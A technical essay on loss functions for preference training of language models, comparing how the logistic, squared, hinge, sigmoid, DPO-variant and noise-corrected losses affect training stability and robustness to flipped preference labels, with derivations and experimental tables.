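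Pipano and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training. χPO is an earlier variant whose generator, ½(t − 1)² + t log t, is convex.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
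| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

SquaredPO remained stable under long training, while DPO deteriorated badly. Displacement was also more persistent under DPO, where 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After one epoch, the two performed almost equally on general benchmarks, with MT-Bench scores of 7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO.

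SquaredPO was also never much better than the starting model, so part of its stability may come from changing the model's summaries very little. The hyperparameters were standard choices for DPO, which may have limited its improvement. Non-convexity does not seem to explain the stability, because χPO also avoided most of DPO's decline with a convex generator.

Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory of displacement describes optimal solutions and leaves out the optimiser and training dynamics. The same limit applies to calibration, rank preservation and the theorem in *DPO Unchained*, which concern what a loss favours or how one can derive it. DiscoPOP is just as well calibrated at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.05, but training at β = 0.01 still left the model writing mostly negative reviews.

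## Which properties of a loss's shape make training stable or unstable?

Calibration does not distinguish the DiscoPOP run that worked from the one that failed, so the cause must lie in how training proceeded. The loss's slope affects this through its sign, its size, how fast it changes, and its behavior at extreme margins. Convexity constrains only some of these features.

### What counts as unstable

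Instability covers several faults that show up in training logs:

- A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss that later subsides.
- In divergence, the loss or the gradient norm (the gradient's length) keeps growing. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a study of GRPO's training dynamics, looks for a straight rising line when the gradient norm is plotted on a logarithmic scale.
- NaN values appear, as they did in DiscoPOP's runs at high β.
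- A run stalls when its loss stays high while its gradient is close to zero.
- A run is sensitive if a small change in learning rate or β turns success into failure.

A loss that rises on some steps doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong, because training with large steps often oscillates and still reaches a low loss. Stalling is easy to overlook because a stalled run has smooth curves.

The table gives the slope f′(z) of five losses.

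| Loss | z = −10 | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.00005 |
| Exponential | −22,026 | −2.72 | −1.00 | −0.37 | −0.00005 |
| Squared | −22 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +18 |
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | −1 | jumps from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | −0.00005 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.00005 |

The first four losses are all convex, but the magnitudes of their slopes at z = −10 range from 1 to 22,026. At z = 0, where training starts, their slopes differ by at most a factor of four. Large differences appear only once some margins have moved far from zero. How soon that happens depends on β, because z = −10 corresponds to ρ = −100 at β = 0.1 but only ρ = −10 at β = 1.

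### The sign and size of the slope

A linear model shows what sign and size each contribute. Take a reward head on a frozen language model, so that pair i has margin w·xᵢ, where w is the weight vector and xᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features, scaled to length at most 1. Assume the pairs are separable, meaning that some unit vector w* gives every pair a margin of at least γ > 0. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a constant step size η. (In this section η is always the step size.)

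If f′ is never positive, each step adds η times the average of |f′(zᵢ)|xᵢ over the pairs to w. Every xᵢ has a component of at least γ along w*, so each step moves w at least ηγG in that direction, where G is the average of |f′(zᵢ)|. This holds at any step size, whether or not f is convex.

Where a loss has a positive slope, training on a pair pushes its margin down instead of up. DiscoPOP has a positive slope at z = 0, so its first step moves away from w*, and at β = 0.01 the IMDb run never recovered. The squared loss has a positive slope only past z = 1, where the model already ranks the pair correctly. Even so, a pair at z = 10 pushes in the wrong direction with nine times the force of a correct push from a pair at z = 0.

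Progress along w* isn't enough, because w can also grow in other directions. Suppose |f′| never exceeds B, and |f′(z)|·z never exceeds M at positive margins. One step then adds at most 2ηM + η²B² to the squared length of w. After T steps the length is at most √(T(2ηM + η²B²)), while the component along w* is at least ηγ times the sum of the G values. A component can't exceed the length, so

average of G over T steps ≤ √(2M/η + B²) / (γ√T).

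The average slope size has to shrink towards zero, however large the step size. If the slope is close to zero only at large positive margins, gradient descent must reach a point where every pair has a positive margin. This applies to the logistic loss (B = 1, M ≈ 0.28) and the hinge loss (B = 1, M = 1).

The argument is a simple form of the classical convergence proof for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa, 2025) uses a sharper version to prove convergence at any constant step size for many convex losses with bounded slopes. The paper gives faster guaranteed rates for losses that reach exactly zero at a finite margin, such as the modified Huber loss, which is a straight line at very negative margins, then a parabola, then zero.

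The exponential loss has no bound B, and Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that this can make training diverge. They showed that, under mild conditions on separable data, gradient descent minimises the logistic loss at every constant step size. They also gave a dataset of two examples on which the exponential loss diverges at every step size of 4 or more.

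In preference terms, their two pairs have margins γw + v and γw − v, where w and v are the two weights. Raising w increases both margins, while changing v increases one and decreases the other. The table shows how the total loss changes from w = 0 and v = 1, with γ = 0.2.

| Step | Logistic loss, η = 20 | Exponential loss, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 7.44 | 2,718 |
| 2 | 10.14 | about e^10,430 |
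| 5 | 4.32 | – |
| 10 | 1.12 | – |
| 11 | 0.03 | – |

Under both losses, v overshoots zero and one pair ends up badly misranked. Under the logistic loss, the slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so v moves by at most 20 per step and stays between −20 and 20, while w keeps growing until both margins are positive. Under the exponential loss, the misranked pair's slope grows with the overshoot, so each overshoot causes a larger one. After two steps the loss is far too large to represent in standard floating point.

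Both losses are convex and monotone, and they have nearly the same slope at large positive margins. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work found the two losses behave alike when steps are small, and they attribute the difference at large steps to the logistic loss's bounded gradient.

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later extended the positive result to some nonlinear networks with a trainable hidden layer, using the logistic loss. The paper proves that the loss falls at every step once it drops below a threshold inversely proportional to the step size. Training is guaranteed to reach that threshold if the data are linearly separable and the activation function's slope is bounded away from zero. With a suitably large step size, the loss after t steps is roughly of order 1/t², while runs whose loss falls at every step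 from the start do no better than order 1/t.

The same two phases also appeared in a setting the theory does not cover, a four-layer network trained on 6,000 images of aeroplanes and cars. At a step size of 0.2, the loss oscillated and then fell steadily, and final test accuracy was higher than at a step size of 0.005.

Guarantees for linear models have since become much stronger. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent with a step size of 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) extends related results to multiclass classification.

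Preference data are often not separable, because raters disagree. *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) points out that on non-separable data the logistic loss usually has its minimum at finite weights, and that gradient descent is then unstable above some step size. This limit on the step size comes from the loss's curvature.

### How fast the slope changes

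Near a minimum with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than the last. The classical rule is therefore to keep η below 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

The loss affects sharpness mainly through f″, which scales the loss-curvature term f″(z)∇z∇zᵀ. For squared loss, f″ is 2 at every margin, so fitting the pairs does not loosen the limit this term places on the step size. For logistic loss, f″ is at most 1/4 and falls to 0.007 at z = 5, so on separable data the limit loosens as the margins grow. At z = 0, the squared loss has eight times the curvature of the logistic loss. A factor of four comes from its steeper slope, which a lower learning rate would offset, and the remaining factor of two comes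 from a difference in shape.

The squared and logistic losses also behave differently when the step size η is above the stability limit. If raters split evenly on a pair and the margin z is the only trainable weight, the average squared loss is z² + 1, and its limit is η = 1. At η = 1.5, the margin doubles in size and changes sign at every step, so it diverges. The limit for logistic loss is η = 8. At η = 12, the margin ends up alternating between about −2.6 and +2.6 rather than diverging, because the loss's bounded slope limits the size of each step.

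Neural networks often train at the limit of stability. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss fluctuated but fell over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose to the new limit. The curvature reached during training therefore depends partly on η, so f″ alone isn't enough to determine a safe learning rate.

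Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, asks which losses can still converge when training starts just above the limit. He studies the two-weight network z = w₁w₂ and looks at a minimum of the loss ℓ. His theorem applies if

3ℓ‴(z)² − ℓ⁗(z)·ℓ″(z) > 0

at that minimum. The margin then oscillates, which gradually reduces w₁² + w₂², and with it the sharpness, until training converges just below the limit.

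The condition has little to do with convexity. On a pair with an even split, the left-hand side is 1/32 for the convex logistic loss and also 1/32 for the non-convex Savage loss. Both losses meet the condition for every other split too. For squared loss it is exactly 0, because the third and fourth derivatives vanish, so the theorem doesn't apply. (Other researchers have proved convergence for squared loss in this setting by different methods.)

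Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied language models of up to 787 million parameters, trained with AdamW. At many points during training, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated further steps. In one example, the approximation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the run was close to its stability limit. Runs were often but not always this close to the limit, and the pattern disappeared at low learning rates and small batch sizes. Preference training usually uses much lower learning rates than pretraining, so it may often stay below the limit.

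To get that result, they first had to remove the effect of negative curvature. If a quadratic has curvature −κ in some direction, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance along that direction by 1 + ηκ, so the quadratic approximation diverges at every learning rate. They found such negative curvature in every pretraining run they examined, yet the real runs stayed stable. Their models trained on cross-entropy, which is convex in the outputs, so the negative curvature came from the network. Negative curvature from f therefore doesn't by itself imply divergence.

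Corners in a loss are less of a problem than the classical rule suggests. The hinge loss has unbounded curvature at its corner, z = 1, but the perceptron argument still applies to it. The loss has a slope of size 1 for any pair below z = 1, so with n separable pairs, G is at least 1/n until every pair reaches z = 1. The bound then implies that the loss reaches zero within n²(1 + 2/η)/γ² steps, for any step size η.

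### Plateaus at very negative margins

The sigmoid loss always decreases as the margin grows, and its slope and curvature never exceed 1/4 and 0.1 in magnitude. It can't diverge the way the exponential loss does. Its weakness is that it is nearly flat at very negative margins.

The table shows how long an isolated pair takes to rise back to z = 0 when steps are very small. One unit of time is how long a slope of −1 takes to raise the margin by 1.

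| Loss | From z = −1 | From z = −3 | From z = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Squared | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Logistic | 1.6 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Sigmoid | 4.4 | 26 | 22,046 |

The steep losses recover fastest, but they are also the ones that can overshoot. Recovery time grows roughly in proportion to the distance for the logistic and hinge losses, and exponentially with the distance for the sigmoid loss.

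Reinforcement learning has a well-studied version of this problem. In softmax policy gradient, a policy has one score per action, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and gradient ascent raises the expected reward. With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, the expected reward is σ(z), where z is the first action's score minus the second's. The shortfall from the maximum reward is 1 − σ(z), which is the sigmoid loss.

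Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this method reaches the best policy even though the objective is not concave, the counterpart of convexity when maximising. For a single decision with a unique best action a*, they showed that

gradient norm ≥ π(a*) × (best possible reward − current expected reward).

The gradient can therefore vanish only at the optimum or when the best action's probability goes to zero. They proved that this probability stays above a positive constant c throughout training, and that the shortfall after t steps is at most 1/(c²t).

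Guaranteed convergence can still be very slow. In one example, three actions had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Convergence can be even slower when the problem involves many successive decisions. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes cases that take exponential time or longer.

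Mei and colleagues also found that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, speeds up convergence to an exponential rate even though the objective remains non-concave. The policy then converges to a slightly different optimum.

Margins defined relative to a reference model avoid the worst starting points, since every pair begins at z = 0, where the sigmoid slope is steepest. Methods without a reference model, such as SimPO, lack this protection because a pair can start with a negative margin. A pair can also reach the plateau later if updates on other pairs lower its margin. This happens in the earlier eleven-pair example, where the pairs are separable and the average slope shrinks to zero, as the perceptron bound requires, but one margin goes to minus infinity. Training converges in the policy-gradient setting because each action has its own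 score and the best action's score rises at every step.

### What studies of preference training report

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to ρ has size βσ(−βρ). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this weight as an effective learning rate that changes with each response, and applies a similar analysis to IPO, SLiC and SimPO. A larger β makes the weight larger at ρ = 0 but also makes it fall faster as ρ grows. As ρ rises from 0 to 20, the weight falls from 0.05 to 0.012 at β = 0.1, and from 0.5 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 1.

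*Reg-DPO* (2025), a study of video generation, reports that with a larger β, its measure of DPO's gradient started higher and fell more sharply. The gradients oscillated, then became close to zero, and training stopped improving too early. Training with the convex logistic loss stalls here because the loss's slope approaches zero as the margin grows, and the model can reach large positive margins on the training pairs before its outputs are good.

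*CompassDPO* (2026) shows, in theory and in measurements, that a few misranked pairs can also dominate the gradient late in a DPO run. Suppose 90% of pairs have reached z = 3, the other 10% are at z = −3, and the gradient of the margin has the same norm for every pair. Each misranked pair then has 20 times the weight of a correctly ranked one and about 400 times the squared gradient norm, so the misranked pairs account for 98% of the squared gradient norm summed over all pairs.

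The full gradient is f′(z)·β·∇ρ, so it can be large even when the slope f′(z) is bounded. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that ∇ρ can be large and noisy for pairs the model already ranks fairly well. If so, DPO's small weight on these pairs reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that DPO's gradient can explode as the rejected answer's probability π approaches zero, because the derivative of the loss with respect to π contains a factor of 1/π. That derivative does blow up, but training updates the network's weights rather than π itself. The gradient of π with respect to the weights is π·∇log π, and its factor of π cancels the 1/π, leaving DPO's usual weighting factor times ∇log π. The argument therefore isn't good evidence that the logistic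 loss is unstable.

The concern about IPO is better founded. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that IPO's slope can be arbitrarily large, which could destabilise stochastic gradient descent. In its original form, (ρ − 1/β)², IPO has a slope of −2/β with respect to ρ at the start of training. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 steepens this initial slope from −20 to −200, while DPO's flattens from −0.05 to −0.005. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits one loss could be hundreds or thousands of times too large or too small for the other.

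Hinge losses avoid large slopes. *RePO* (2025) replaces SimPO's logistic function with a hinge, so all pairs below a target margin have the same weight and pairs above it have none. *RePO* also proves that SimPO's gradient weights approach this rule as β goes to infinity. A logistic loss therefore becomes less smooth as β grows. Its curvature with respect to the log-ratio is at most β²/4, which is 0.0025 at β = 0.1 but 6.25 at β = 5.

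### What Adam and gradient clipping hide

Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent, and the methods used in practice remove some of these differences. Gradient clipping, for example, scales down a batch's gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. In the two-pair example, clipping the exponential loss's gradient to length 1 would stop the divergence, because v could then move by at most 4 per step.

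*Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions* (2025) studies convex functions whose curvature may grow in proportion to their gradient, as it does for the exponential loss. It proves that clipped stochastic gradient descent converges on these functions about as fast as on ordinary smooth functions, up to logarithmic factors and additive terms.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so it largely cancels the difference in scale between IPO and DPO. It also scales up tiny gradients, which can help a run recover when all the pairs are on a sigmoid plateau.

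Neither tool changes how much one pair counts relative to the rest of its batch. The table assumes a batch of 64 pairs, 63 of them at z = 0, and shows the remaining pair's share of the total slope size. With equal weighting, its share would be 1.6%.

| Loss | Last pair at z = −3 | Last pair at z = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 24% | 99.7% |
| Squared | 6.0% | 15% |
| Logistic | 2.9% | 3.1% |
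| Hinge | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sigmoid | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

Under the exponential loss, clipping the batch gradient would keep its length safe, but one pair would still determine almost all of its direction. A bounded slope limits each pair's contribution separately, which batch clipping can't do.

Adam can also prolong the damage from a large gradient. Suppose one batch's gradient is 1,000 times its usual size and Adam's running average of squared gradients has the common decay rate of 0.999. Adam divides each update by the square root of that average, so the next updates are about 32 times smaller than usual, and the effect takes about 7,000 steps to fade. The DiscoPOP search trained each model for only about 100 steps, so a spike like this would shrink updates for the rest of the run. Clipping the gradient before it reaches Adam prevents this.

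Adam can cause instability too, even when the loss is convex. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) demonstrates spikes on f(θ) = ½θ². As θ approaches the minimum, the shrinking gradients reduce Adam's divisor, which raises the effective learning rate until it exceeds the stability limit set by the curvature. Adam adds a small constant to the divisor. Raising that constant to 10⁻³, at a learning rate of 0.001, kept the effective rate below the limit, and Adam then reached losses as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰.

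Sharpness alone is therefore a poor predictor of Adam's stability. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a different measure, the "active curvature". A preference loss whose slope shrinks as margins grow could trigger the same mechanism late in training, so the shape of f at negative margins isn't necessarily the cause of a spike in a DPO run.

### How much convexity adds

A convex loss with f′(0) < 0 has no plateaus on misranked pairs and never pushes their margins in the wrong direction. Its slope can still get arbitrarily steep, change arbitrarily fast, or turn positive at large margins. Knowing only that a loss is convex, one could rule out a failure like DiscoPOP's at β = 0.01, but not a divergence like that of the exponential loss.

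Once the slope of a loss is known, also knowing whether the loss is convex helps little in predicting stability on separable data. The perceptron bound requires a slope that is never positive, stays bounded, and approaches zero only at large positive margins, fast enough that |f′(z)|·z stays bounded. PADLL, the non-convex loss from the DiscoPOP search, meets these conditions. The computed magnitude of its slope never exceeds 0.45 and is at least 0.225 at every negative margin. Gradient descent on a reward head with separable pairs must therefore reach a correct ranking under PADLL at any step size. The exponential loss has no such guarantee, even though it is convex.

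Convexity matters in its own right when no setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. In the earlier example with margins w and −4w, the sigmoid loss had a poor local minimum and the logistic loss did not. Wrong labels are a common cause of such conflicts. They can also make a steep slope on misranked pairs less desirable, because the slope that helps the model correct a ranking error also pushes it to fit a wrong label.

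## Do non-convex losses help when preference labels are wrong?

A wrongly labelled pair lists the worse answer as the chosen one. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, whether people or language models provide them. As a model learns from the correctly labelled pairs, it gradually assigns a higher reward to the better answer in the wrongly labelled pairs too, so their margins become negative.

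A decreasing convex loss has its largest gradient on pairs with very negative margins, which can include mislabeled pairs. If a decreasing loss is bounded, its gradient must shrink toward zero at very negative margins. This smaller gradient on pairs that may be mislabeled is the main argument for using a non-convex preference loss.

### One flipped label

Suppose a single weight w sets the margins of ten pairs, each comparing a polite answer with a rude one. Nine pairs list the polite answer as chosen, so their margin is w. The tenth has a flipped label, so its margin is −w. The table compares the total pull of the nine correct pairs on w with the pull of the flipped one.

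| w | Logistic: nine correct | Logistic: one flipped | Sigmoid: nine correct | Sigmoid: one flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Suppose a model assigns the same reward margin w to ten preference pairs, but one pair's label is flipped, so its margin counts as −w. Under the logistic loss, training stops at w = log 9 ≈ 2.2, where the flipped pair's gradient cancels the combined gradient of the other nine. The sigmoid loss has the same slope at w and −w, so the flipped pair always contributes a tenth of the total gradient magnitude, and w keeps growing.

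The model trained with the logistic loss still ranks politeness correctly here, but this loss does more harm if the model can memorise the flipped pair. Suppose a second weight affects only that pair. At w = 3, the logistic loss changes this weight 21 times as fast as the sigmoid loss does.

Language models have plenty of capacity to memorise. Liang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the TL;DR summarisation data and trained Mistral-7B with DPO. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three.

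### Can label noise defeat every convex loss?

The best-known theoretical case against convex losses comes from boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010), Long and Servedio considered decreasing convex losses that have a negative slope at zero and approach zero at large margins. For every such loss and every label-flip rate between 0 and ½, they constructed a dataset that boosting learns well from clean labels. When labels are flipped at random at that rate, boosting does no better than random guessing. Stopping early or limiting the total weight of the votes doesn't prevent this.

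Their construction carries over to a reward head with two weights:

- A quarter of the pairs have margin w₁.
- Another quarter have margin 0.02(w₁ + 5w₂).
- The remaining half have margin 0.02(w₁ − w₂).

The weights (1, 0) rank every pair correctly. But if 20% of the labels flip at random, the average logistic loss is lowest near (1.5, 6.8), where half of the pairs have a margin of about −0.1 and are therefore ranked incorrectly.

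The logistic loss fails here because of the first group, whose margins respond strongly to w₁. Once w₁ passes about 1.4, the flipped pairs in that group outweigh the correct ones. The second group can then gain margin only by increasing w₂, which lowers the margins of the half that depends on w₁ − w₂. If no pairs were flipped, w₁ would keep growing and all the margins would end up positive.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson replied in *Random Classification Noise Does Not Defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice* (2023) that the failure comes from using linear classifiers, and showed that a convex booster can succeed with richer models such as decision trees. The example above supports them, because if each group had its own adjustable margin, the logistic loss with 20% flips would give all three a margin of log 4 ≈ 1.4.

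Liang and colleagues derive the general effect of flipped labels on DPO. If a fraction P of raters prefer an answer and labels flip at rate ε, the best predicted probability moves from P to P + ε(1 − 2P). For ε below ½, the prediction moves closer to ½ but never crosses it.

A language model is much more flexible than a two-weight reward head, so noise is less likely to make it learn a wrong ranking in this way. But flexibility also lets it memorise individual wrong labels, since a typical dataset contains each pair only once. So the reply by Mansour and colleagues doesn't settle whether a convex loss is safe for language models.

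### Why symmetric losses keep the same minimum

A symmetric loss has f(z) + f(−z) = K, so if each label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)f(z) + εf(−z)
= (1 − ε)f(z) + ε[K − f(z)]
= (1 − 2ε)f(z) + εK.

The expected training loss is therefore the clean loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε, plus a constant. For any ε below ½, the two losses have the same minimisers, no matter how restricted the model is, and their gradients point in the same direction. In the two-weight example, gradient descent on the expected sigmoid loss, starting from zero with small steps, keeps every margin positive.

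This result holds on average over all possible label flips, but a real dataset contains only one set of flips. At ε = 0.4, the expected gradient is a fifth of its clean size, but the random variation between pairs doesn't shrink with it, so getting the same signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly 25 times as many pairs.

Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to label noise that depends on the order of the answers in a pair. Suppose the first answer is better in 80% of pairs and those labels are always right, while half of the labels on the other pairs are wrong. They treat this as equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 10%, because swapping two answers also swaps the label.

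The equivalence holds only if an answer's position reveals nothing about its content. One of the paper's motivating examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. This annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better, and training with any calibrated loss pushes the model to rank the worse answer higher on those pairs.

### The unhinged loss

Robustness to uniform flips does not require a non-convex loss. The unhinged loss, f(z) = 1 − z, is symmetric because f(z) + f(−z) = 2, and convex because it is a straight line. Straight lines are the only losses with both properties. If f(z) is convex, so is f(−z), but symmetry makes f(−z) equal to a constant minus f(z), which is concave. A function that is both convex and concave must be a straight line.

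The unhinged loss gives every pair the same weight forever, so a reward head trained with it just moves in the direction of the average feature difference. In the two-weight example this direction ranks every pair correctly. (Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply, since the unhinged loss never levels off.)

But equal weighting can fail even on clean labels. In the earlier example of ten pairs with margin w₁ and one with margin w₂ − 2w₁, the average direction is proportional to (8, 1). Moving in that direction lowers the eleventh pair's margin without limit, and the pair's weight never increases to correct this. Rafailov and colleagues also found that equal weights can make a language model degenerate.

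Near z = 0, every smooth loss with f′(0) < 0 behaves like the unhinged loss, because f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)z. Early in training, the choice of loss should therefore make little difference to noise robustness. In the two-weight example, even the logistic loss ranks every pair correctly at first, and misranks some pairs only once w₂ exceeds w₁.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for this early phase, covering a limited number of steps during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. The loss function f must either have f′(0) < 0 and bounded curvature at non-negative margins, or be the hinge loss. It doesn't have to be convex, so the theorem covers the sigmoid and Savage losses as well as the logistic and squared losses.

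Their model of the data is simple. Prompts form two clusters on a sphere in d dimensions, and each answer is a single token, with opposite preferences in the two clusters. If s measures how tightly the clusters are packed, the share of new pairs that the model misranks is at most

c·exp(−ds²/(5(2 + s))), for a constant c.

With N training pairs and well-separated clusters, this holds with high probability for flip rates up to ½ minus a term of order ((2 + s)/s)·√(log N/N). A convex loss can therefore tolerate a lot of label noise when the dataset is large and well separated, at least early in training. Looser clusters need more data for the same tolerance.

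### Correcting a convex loss for noise

Another approach keeps the logistic loss and corrects it for an assumed flip rate ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the losses for the given label and the opposite label, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the second term instead and rescales the result.

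For the logistic loss, f(−z) = f(z) + z, so both methods simplify:

cDPO: f(z) + εz

rDPO: f(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

Both only add a linear term to the logistic loss, so both are convex. rDPO in effect blends the logistic and unhinged losses. At ε = 0.4, the linear term adds a weight of 2 to every pair, while the logistic part adds at most 1, so the weights on correct and flipped pairs are much closer to equal.

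Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the expected rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. This needs no assumption about the model class, so rDPO solves the two-weight example too. For log-linear policies with d parameters and n pairs, and a starting policy that covers the features well, they bound the gap between the learned policy's reward and the best policy's by a term of order

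(1/(1 − 2ε))·√(d/n).

Keeping this bound the same at ε = 0.4 as on clean data again takes 25 times as many pairs.

There is also a non-convex correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model with random flips, the exact likelihood gives the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

The exact likelihood loss never exceeds −log ε, so it can't be convex. Chowdhury and colleagues start from this loss and show that cDPO is a convex upper bound on it. The table gives the best margin under several losses for a pair on which 90% of raters agree, with ε set to 20% for cDPO, rDPO and the exact likelihood.

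| Loss | Convex? | Best margin, no flips | Best margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Yes | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | Yes | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | Yes | No limit | 2.20 |
| Exact likelihood | No | No limit | 2.20 |
| Savage | No | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Unhinged | Yes | No limit | No limit |
| Sigmoid | No | No limit | No limit |

Flipped preference labels shrink the reward margin that minimizes the logistic loss, and cDPO shrinks it further. rDPO restores the margin to its value under clean labels if its assumed flip rate is correct. If that rate is set too high, rDPO has no finite minimum for pairs on which annotators strongly agree. Flipped labels also move the minimum of the Savage loss, which is non-convex and bounded, so those two properties alone don't prevent the shift.

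Liang and colleagues' comparison of rDPO with DPO on three datasets and two models fits this account of rDPO. Without added flips, rDPO's win rate was 0.6 to 3.6 points lower than DPO's across the six comparisons, but with 40% of labels flipped it was 0.5 to 10.8 points higher. An assumed flip rate ε that was too high for the data without added flips would explain the lower win rates, since rDPO and DPO are identical at ε = 0.

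*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu et al., 2025) also keeps the logistic function but gives each pair its own target margin. Ambiguous pairs get lower targets, which reduces their weight. Comparisons with rDPO need some care because the paper prints cDPO's formula under rDPO's name.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each image's true reward was its digit, and the Bradley-Terry model generated the labels. They trained a small convolutional network as a reward model on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs, then measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 test pairs. The table shows averages over five seeds.

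| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

When 30% of labels are flipped, the sigmoid loss is nearly 15 points more accurate than the logistic loss, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 0.7. The hinge loss does no better than the logistic loss, so a bounded slope alone isn't enough. The unhinged loss stays almost as accurate with up to 20% of labels flipped, as the theory predicts, but its accuracy on unflipped labels is 12 points below that of the logistic loss.

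The ramp and sigmoid losses also perform best without added flips. But even those labels are noisy, because Bradley-Terry sampling marks the smaller of two neighbouring digits as preferred 27% of the time. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of these labels contradict the digits' order.

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 training pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. After fine-tuning on the chosen answers, the model trained for one epoch on the pairs, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss. For 1,024 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answers with reference answers. The ROPO column uses only that method's loss, a blend of the logistic and sigmoid losses. The table gives win rates in per cent.

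| Dataset and share of labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
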